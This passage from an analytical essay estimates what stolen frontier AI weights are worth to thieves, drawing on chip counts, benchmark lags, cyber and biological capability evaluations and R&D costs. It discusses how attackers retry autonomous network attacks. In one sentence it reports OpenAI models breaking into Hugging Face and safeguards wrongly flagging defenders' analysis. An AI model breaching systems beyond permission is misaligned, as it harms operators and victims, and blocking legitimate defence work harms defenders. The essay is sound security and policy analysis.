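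Ord's own work supports this objection. He notes that a user who applies very high inference to a small number of important tasks could "suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model". He is discussing rules that cover only models above a certain amount of training compute, because extra inference could lift a smaller model to the level of those covered. The same point applies to a thief. A security agency with one rack could use all of it on a single problem, while a commercial provider with thousands of racks has to share them among its customers. The plateaus limit this gain, but the agency would still get far more from the weights than Ord's calculation for a large service suggests.

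### Who has the chips

Very few groups could run a copied model on the scale of a leading developer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in the autumn of 2025 and used about 480,000 of them to run models. That total has grown since then, as Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has been rising about threefold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

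Estimates for China are less certain. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the work done by Chinese AI systems, including chatbots, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance, and concludes that running them all takes at least 431,000 H100-equivalents. China may therefore use no more chips to run AI than OpenAI alone used in 2025, although the Chinese figure is a minimum.

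The same article puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including training chips and idle chips. A colleague of the author had estimated 2.7 million by adding up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western computing power. The two estimates are close, but the first depends on the uncertain assumption that 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment. The author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give totals from about 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

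Both estimates are hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' claim that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world total in January 2026. If China had 2.7 million of those 15 million, the United States could have had at most about 4.5 times as much, even if it owned all the rest. The counts may date from different months and may treat smuggled and rented chips differently. A median estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

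Counting in H100-equivalents also hides differences between chips. The Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch index of how many agents a chip can serve at once. By that index, one GB300 can serve as many agents as eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip, though its advantage in raw operations is much smaller. In a test with Moonshot's Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on older or domestic chips, they can run fewer agents than their share of raw computing power suggests.

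These limits would not prevent the Chinese government from using a copied model. The smaller fleet in the example has the raw computing power of about 40,000 H100s, less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's low-end estimate of what China already uses to run AI. Officials could take that many chips from less urgent work for a military or intelligence project. Offering the model to hundreds of millions of people would require a much larger share of China's chips, and the companies now using them would have to give up some of their own services.

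## How fast a copied model falls behind

A copied model keeps all the abilities it had when it was copied, and a better harness may add more. It loses value only because other models improve, and how quickly it loses value depends on what we measure.

We could measure how far the copy trails the newest model, which matters to a thief who wants to compete with the developer. We could also measure how long the thief would otherwise have needed to train or download an equally good model, or the copy's replacement cost, meaning what it would cost today to train a model as good. A copy can do badly by one measure and well by another. For example, a copy that has been surpassed by a newer model may still be something that nobody in its holder's country could build.

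### A simple illustration

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released a year later.

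Suppose the frontier keeps rising by g points a year, and the thief's own programme always trails it by L years. The thief copies the leading model on the day it comes out. If F is that model's score and t is the number of years since the theft, the scores are:

newest model = F + g × t

copied model = F

thief's own best model = F + g × (t − L)

The copy falls g points further behind the newest model every year, whoever the thief is. Its advantage over the thief's own work is the second line minus the third:

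advantage = g × (L − t)

On the first day the advantage is g × L points. It shrinks steadily and reaches zero after exactly L years, when the thief's own programme produces a model as good as the copy. On a graph the advantage forms a triangle with height g × L and base L, and the area of the triangle is the total gain:

total gain = ½ × g × L²

The unit is the point-year, which means being one index point better off for one year. With g at 14 points a year, the results are:

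| Thief's usual lag | Advantage on the first day | Time until own work catches up | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 4 months | 0.8 point-years |
| 7 months | 8 points | 7 months | 2.4 point-years |
| 14 months | 16 points | 14 months | 9.5 point-years |
| 24 months | 28 points | 24 months | 28 point-years |

A thief who is 24 months behind gains 36 times as much from a copied model as one who is four months behind, although the lag is only six times as long. The gain grows with the square of the lag because a thief who is further behind gets a bigger advantage and also keeps it for longer.

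Under this formula, the gain also depends heavily on when the thief can start using the model. If a thief who is normally six months behind needs two months to work out the model's architecture and find enough chips, only four months of advantage remain, and the total gain falls by more than half. For a thief who is 24 months behind, the same delay would reduce the gain by only about a sixth. If the thief with the six-month lag instead copied the model three months before its release, the advantage would last nine months and the total gain would more than double. This supports Banerjee's view that unreleased models are the ones most worth stealing.

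This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that progress is steady, that the thief does not use the copy to speed up research, and that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If a model needs a score of 155 to do some job reliably, the step from 154 to 155 is worth more than the ten points before it.

### How long a model stays in the lead

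The frontier advances one release at a time. Epoch AI has counted how long each leading model kept the top score on its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. When Epoch made the count, the longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median for the 17 leaders after GPT-4 was about seven weeks. Claude Fable 5 has since passed GPT-5.5 Pro, which had led for 47 days, close to that median.

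These figures make the lead look slightly more fragile than it is, because Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Fable 5 was still in the lead 12 weeks later, on 1 September 2026, when Epoch last updated its trend.

Even so, a thief who stole the best model in the world would usually have the best model for only about two months. We can use the same figure to estimate what a leading American company would gain by stealing from another. If its own next model was about seven weeks away, the formula gives a total gain of 0.13 point-years, a sixth of what a thief with a four-month lag would get, so the company would be taking an enormous legal risk for very little gain.

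### How far behind the open-weight models are

For most other thieves, the important comparison is with models they can download for free. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

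The four-month figure depends on a generous test of catching up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

The longer figure fits Epoch's other results better. The average gap in scores was eight points, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far. The difference matters because a thief with a seven-month lag gains about three times as much from a copy as one with a four-month lag.

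Epoch gives two reasons why the lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading closed developers also do not always release their most capable models, so the true frontier may be ahead of the one Epoch can measure.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that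 network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

The lag therefore seems longer for work that requires a model to plan and act for a long time. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, though, because it had fewer of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern more strongly. It matched a five-month-old frontier model on the short tasks, but on the networks it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

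Several others have measured the lag with different tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also evaluated GLM-5.2. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores.

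| Measured by | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | Best available | About 7 months |
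| Raschka | Closed models' earlier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Closed models' earlier scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Most of the results for the gap fall between four and seven months. AISI says the gap in hacking was between six and ten months for models released during most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

In early December 2026, Raschka put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models. Tom's Hardware reported that the same model scored 47 points on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative scores. Both accounts can be right, because a lag in days measures how long ago closed models reached the open-weight model's present level. If closed models have improved very quickly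 since then, the open-weight model can be only three months behind and still score far lower. Nobody can yet say how long it will take to reach Fable 5.2's level.

Benchmarks may also miss differences that users notice. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, a month after o1, and scored only three points below it on Epoch's index. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. If they are right, the practical lag in early 2025 was much longer than the index suggested, and the index now reflects the practical lag more closely.

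### What copies of four past leaders would have been worth

Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough check on the illustration. The table below covers four models that led the index, assuming that someone copied each on its release day. It shows how long it took before any company released a higher-scoring model, and before a higher-scoring open-weight model was available.

| Model copied | Time until a better model | Time until a better open-weight model |
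|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 352 days | 16 months (Llama 3.1) |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98 days | 7 months (Qwen3) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 61 days | 8 months (GLM-5.1) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 56 days | 7 months (Kimi K3) |

The last figure counts from the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, but the company planned to publish the weights about two weeks later.

The time in the lead shrank from nearly a year to less than two months. The time before anyone could download something better also fell after GPT-4, but it has since stayed at seven or eight months. This second measure is longer than Epoch's headline lag mainly because it requires a downloadable model to score strictly higher. A thief who copied GPT-5.2 Pro would have had the best model for eight weeks, and a better model than any downloadable one for more than half a year. Over the longer period the best score rose by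 about seven points, so the copy would have ended up clearly behind the best models on sale but still close to them.

### Years of advantage, or months

Nevo's claim in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that theft might bring years of advantage is compatible with the copy soon being out of date. The copy falls behind the newest model at the same speed whoever holds it, but Nevo is comparing it with what the thief would have had without the theft. That advantage depends on the lag L in the formula, which can be anything from a few weeks to many years.

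If a country's own programme were five years behind, a copied model would stay better than anything it could make itself for five years. For China, that period would be much shorter. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was longest at the start, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

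Open-weight models put an upper limit on L. The country that is five years behind can download a model that is six or seven months behind the frontier instead of waiting five years for its own programme. Copying the newest closed model would gain it only those six or seven months. The same limit applies to nearly every thief who could use a copy, because almost anyone with enough chips and skill to run a copied frontier model could run an open-weight one instead.

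A copied model could stay ahead of free ones for much longer when Nevo gave the interview. The RAND report he was discussing came out in 2024, and the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index appeared only that July. Someone who had copied GPT-4 on its release day would have had 16 months before a free model overtook it. Even then, "years of advantage" was a slight exaggeration for a thief who could download models. It was still a reasonable description because the best models might have stayed closed, but it is a poor one now.

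This depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, which they may not do. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the new Qwen4-Max as unavailable for download. If all the leading Chinese developers did the same, L would rise for everyone who relies on free models, though not necessarily by much, because other developers also publish weights. Amazon Ergo was about six months behind in Raschka's comparison, compared with three months for Kimi.

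The ceiling may also be higher for particular abilities. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not show how soon open-weight models will make the same jump. A thief who copied either model might have had a hacking advantage over users of open-weight models for much longer than the average lag suggests. Renting the model would not have been a full substitute, because the developers restrict how customers can use such abilities.

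### Falling prices

A copied model also becomes less attractive as newer models do the same work for less money. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both a closed model and a later open-weight one solved every time. At the developers' listed prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, four months newer, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, five months newer, cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

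These falls are larger than the five- to tenfold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found, but list prices exaggerate the difference for a thief, because Anthropic's price includes a profit that a thief would not pay. The thief would still need the same chips as Anthropic to do the same work, and those chips would probably do far more easy tasks running DeepSeek's model. A thief with a copy of Opus 4.5 might therefore have switched to a free model for routine work within five months and kept the copy for long attacks on networks, where DeepSeek's model was much weaker.

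### What it would cost to train an equal model

Replacement cost matters to a thief who could train an equal model but would rather not pay for it. Ord assumes that training cost falls fourfold each year, with part of the fall coming from cheaper chips and the rest from better algorithms.

Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at about 3 times a year, others at about 6, and others at between 16 and 60. Combining the estimate of 3 with the rise of nearly 50% a year in chips' performance per dollar gives roughly Ord's figure. The table shows what each estimate implies for a model that originally cost $200 million to train, about the same as Google's Gemini Ultra. It assumes that chip prices stay the same.

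| Yearly gain from algorithms | Replacement cost after 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $139 million | $67 million | $22 million |
| 6 times | $110 million | $33 million | $5.6 million |
| 16 times | $79 million | $13 million | $0.8 million |
| 60 times | $51 million | $3.3 million | $0.06 million |

At the slowest estimated rate of falling behind, a two-year-old copy would still save its holder as much money as a large research grant provides, but at the fastest it would save less than an engineer's salary.

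Epoch AI's estimates of training compute help explain why the numbers are so far apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scores within a point of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Epoch estimates that it took about a seventh of the compute. A sevenfold fall in eight and a half months is equivalent to about 15-fold in a year. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gives a lower rate. It came out 29 months after GPT-4, scores about 11 points higher and took about a 38th of the compute, a fall of between four and five times a year. The fall would have been larger for a model only as good as GPT-4.

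The choice of starting model also matters a lot. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used nearly eight times as much compute and scored three points lower. Replacement cost would therefore appear to fall much faster if measured from Grok 4 than from GPT-5. Epoch marks its compute figures for both models as speculative, so both calculations are rough.

Rates based on comparing a leader with a later follower are also likely to be higher than rates that count better algorithms alone. A follower knows that the result is possible, can read whatever the leader has published, and may train on the leader's outputs. It may also have tuned its model to the benchmarks. If the thief is a capable developer, the higher rates are still the relevant ones, because it would have most of the same advantages. They are of little use for estimating the replacement cost of a group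 that has never trained a large model, since it would have to build training capacity first.

A government could easily find $100 million for a model it badly wanted, but training the model would still take chips and months of work. The time saved is probably worth more to a government than the money saved, so L is a better guide to the value of the theft than replacement cost.

Developers' own models lose value in the same way, and developers have less time than they once did to charge a premium for having the best one. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, and TecAdmin reports that the better Fable 5.2 costs 20% less to use. Google and OpenAI also released new flagship models within ten days of Fable 5.2. But Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, so it expects to have a use for the model long after a better one appears.

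## Uses for which an older model is enough

A model has relative value when its holder benefits from being ahead of rivals, as a company selling a chatbot does. It has threshold value when its holder only needs it to be able to do a particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. A newer model directly reduces only an older model's relative value.

Nevo worries that a stolen model stays open to misuse after its developer has moved on. This is a worry about threshold value. He is right about the danger, but a model's danger is different from the value of stealing it. Once a free model can do the same harm, the stolen copy no longer gives its holder anything they couldn't download, even though the danger is greater than before.

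The scores used earlier to compare a copy with newer models can show how long a copy offers something unavailable elsewhere:

exclusive time = lag of free models − (copy's score − score the task requires) ÷ yearly rise of the frontier

Suppose a task requires a score of 150, the frontier rises 14 points a year, and free models trail it by seven months. If a stolen copy of the frontier model scores exactly 150, free models won't be able to do the task for another seven months. If the copy scores 154, they will be able to do it in about three and a half months. If it scores 160, free models already score about 152, so the task doesn't require a stolen model. For a task with a fixed threshold, the model most worth stealing is therefore one that has only just reached it.

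A copied model also keeps the original's limitations. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. If someone had stolen the best model of early 2025 for such tasks, it would have stayed inadequate unless further training or a better harness made up the difference.

### Hacking

Until recently China had little reason to steal American AI, Andrew Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises the US Congress. Lohn leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity. In his April testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, he said leading models were beginning to offer a tactical advantage, above all in hacking. In 2025 the company XBow's AI system had topped a ranking of people and firms that find software flaws for rewards. Anthropic was not offering its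 model Mythos to the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that AI companies were more tempting targets because they also held lists of thousands of unfixed flaws. Such a list loses its value as the flaws disappear, but the model can look for new ones.

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable models to the public, but it still limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the September version, to people and organisations it has vetted. The motive Lohn described therefore remains.

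AISI's simulated company network gives the best public measure of how widely the ability to attack networks autonomously has spread. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through its 32-step attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Both models date from April 2026. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot then published the weights. Within about four months, an ability once limited to a few closed models was available for anyone to download, though in a much less reliable form.

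Reliability matters less when an attacker can try many times. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 90% chance in 22. A model that succeeds in six out of ten has a 94% chance in three attempts. Ten runs are too few to estimate either success rate precisely. A full-length simulated run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85 at list prices, so 22 runs would cost less than $2,000.

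More computing power can also make up for some of a model's age. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute used in a run was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of a plateau.

A real network is harder to attack than the simulated one. The evaluators gave the models initial access, and the simulated company had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against an alert target, a failed attempt may be the last, so a model that succeeds six times in ten is far more useful than one that succeeds once in ten.

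The free model was also clearly weaker in other respects. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the best models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. At least in the summer of 2026, a thief who copied one of those closed models would still have had a more capable model than anyone could download.

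Many real attacks don't need the newest model. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own task, and used them against real victims. The tools and techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many approaches. Lohn also noted that most major intrusions have exploited basic lapses, such as default passwords. An old or free model is enough for targets like these.

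### How quickly defenders catch up

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed a previously unknown flaw that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. An attacker who came later with an older model could not have used that flaw.

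AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models, which it calls preparation time. During the lag, only the developers of closed models can offer the most capable systems, and defenders with access can fix the flaws those systems find. People who discover a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days before publishing it, which appears to fit within the lag. A theft would cut the preparation short. Someone who copied a model on its release day could use it without the developer's safeguards before defenders had fixed anything, so most of the value of a stolen hacking model comes early.

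Lohn is less confident that defenders can use the time. He argued that AI can write a patch, but getting it into working systems is the hard part. Some machines cannot easily be restarted, and some patches crash the computers they are installed on. Some software maintainers have closed their bug bounty programmes because they could not handle all the reports. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then look for victims who have not installed it, and AI makes this faster. Newer models could therefore make an old one more useful to attackers by producing many patches that few people install.

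Defenders also have trouble using the best models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation because the safeguards on Anthropic's models wrongly flagged their analysis as an attack. It also describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed that open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

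Lohn concluded in April that nobody yet knew whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. An old hacking model may be of little use after a few months against a bank that patches within days, but it may be nearly as useful as ever after three years against a factory whose machines cannot restart.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. On OpenAI's scale, "High" is one level below "Critical", the top level.

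| Model | Date (2026) | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | CB-1 but not CB-2, a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1 but not CB-2, with "some uncertainty" |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Treated as CB-1 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October | High |

The June finding comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the Opus 5 finding from Anthropic's report on that model, and the Sonnet 5.5 finding from Anthropic's public summary of its tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports OpenAI's rating. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved laboratories, has the same weights but refuses fewer questions about biology.

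Newer models arrived between June and October, but there is no new threshold crossing in these findings, so a copy of the June model would be in the same category as its successors. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found similar results. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the November model about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, against about 22% for human experts. That was only about three points above GPT-6 Astra's September score, and the newer model did worse on two other biology tests, so the holder of an older copy loses very little in this field by falling behind.

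The best public evidence on whether someone with an older model could do much harm with it comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

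So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on that measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, takes this as some reassurance that the effect was not large. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

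This result is not a reliable guide to the models of 2026. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice. A newer model may make fewer of these mistakes, but a copy of a 2025 model would keep making them.

The trial is also limited because it studied beginners. Anyone able to steal and run a frontier model's weights is more likely to be a state, which can employ trained scientists. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" is therefore more relevant evidence, although it is the developer's judgement and not a measurement. The finding that the models fall short of CB-2 is also uncertain because it depends on judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos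 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the finding rests mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged its advice, which are harder to repeat than automated tests.

It is also unclear how soon a free model will offer the same help. AISI warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag covers only hacking.

Most defences against biological weapons do not involve the model. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the layers of defence RAND recommends: limiting access to AI, screening orders for the materials a weapon would need, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Governments have begun to build some of them. The United States tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, and Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Nevo told the newspaper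 that the window for this kind of prevention is open now.

These defences should make an old model less useful to an attacker, but slowly. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight. Governments have to agree on a screening rule and suppliers have to follow it, and no measure makes people generally immune to disease. A copied model that can help with biological weapons is therefore likely to remain dangerous for years, much longer than a hacking model aimed at well-maintained computers.

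### Surveillance, censorship and propaganda

There is much less evidence about how a police state would use a copied model. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) mentions surveillance among the activities Anthropic had stopped on its service, so some people do want a leading American model for surveillance, but that does not show they needed one. Sorting messages, summarising conversations and writing large numbers of political posts are everyday tasks for language models, and a model a year or two old can probably do most of them.

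Lohn's account of Chinese strategy supports this. He argued that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while China is competing on reach by giving away models that are cheaper to develop and good enough for many purposes. If such models satisfy China's customers abroad, they are probably acceptable to much of its security apparatus too, which can already use Chinese models.

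An American model would also bring a political problem. Lohn said Chinese leaders know that a model can carry its designers' worldview and that someone can plant hidden triggers in it. A censor using a stolen model would have to trust it to recognise forbidden opinions that its American developers may have trained it to treat as reasonable. Chinese developers already have to meet the government's content requirements, so their models are a safer choice even if somewhat less capable.

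People under surveillance have few ways to improve their defences. A dissident, for example, cannot patch a telephone network that the state controls. A surveillance model that works today will therefore probably keep nearly all its value to the state for several years. But the state gains little by stealing such a model, because free models became good enough for surveillance long ago. The size of a surveillance system depends more on how much data the state collects and how many chips it can spare than on the model. Lohn expects the supply of sensitive data to grow, because people now save whole conversations with AI systems, including things they would otherwise tell only a therapist or a spouse.

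## The computing power, data and training systems behind the next model

A security service can keep using an old surveillance model for years, but a company or government that wants to stay near the frontier needs a new model every few months. Building one requires chips, data and training systems, which copying an existing model's weights does not provide.

### From experiments to a finished model

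Work on a successor begins with experiments. Researchers train many small models, each with some change to the design or the data, and retest the promising changes in larger models, because an improvement can disappear at scale. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) also include in this stage generating synthetic data, which is text that existing models write for training new ones, and training models that companies never release.

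The developer then settles on one design and carries out the final pre-training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Keeping so many chips in use requires specialised software. Anthropic wrote its own program to divide work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

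During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each practice task many times, and a usually automated grader scores the attempts. Making the attempts is inference, so the developer has to run many copies of the unfinished model while updating its weights.

Developers evaluate the model throughout to learn whether each change helped. Evaluation can use much the same simulated settings as reinforcement learning, but needs far fewer of them. An employee of a company that builds these settings told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, that customers ask for training material perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for tests.

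Once the model is on sale, the developer can learn from customers' requests which jobs people want done and where the model fails, and turn these into practice tasks for the next model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that text from the public internet gives no company an advantage, and that any lasting advantage in data comes from customers' use of the model. Someone who runs a copied model in secret gets feedback only from their own staff.

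### The final run as a share of the bill

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) gives a widely cited cost of $5.576 million for training V3, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million and post-training for $10,000. According to the report, the total covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes.

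Newspapers nevertheless treated the figure as the price of the model. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company as a whole had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million on operating costs. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it.

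Comparing how long the chips spent on V3's official training run is fairer than dividing $1.6 billion by $5.6 million, because High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them for other models and for its customers. SemiAnalysis believes about 10,000 of the chips were H800s, which alone could have done the whole run in 12 days.

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development (R&D). According to press reports of documents shown to investors, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over several years, and Epoch took this to mean that OpenAI had actually spent $2 billion. That brings R&D compute to $5 billion. Epoch put the final runs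 of the models that OpenAI released or announced up to the spring of 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, at about $500 million in total.

These numbers are rough. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter, and Epoch's assumptions about GPT-4.5 allow for a cost of anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. But even $1.2 billion would leave three quarters of the R&D money for other work.

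Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), have since provided firmer data by disclosing their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the models each company had released.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
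| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends on a single video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model, the share would be about 12%. The percentages measure spending, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

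More recent figures from Anthropic show how much it spends on developing models compared with serving them to customers, though they do not separate final training runs from experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

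If developers spend most of their money finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can skip much of the expense. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. The argument still matters for a thief, because it implies that a developer's experimental results may be worth more than the computing power used to get them.

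### How much computing power a new idea takes

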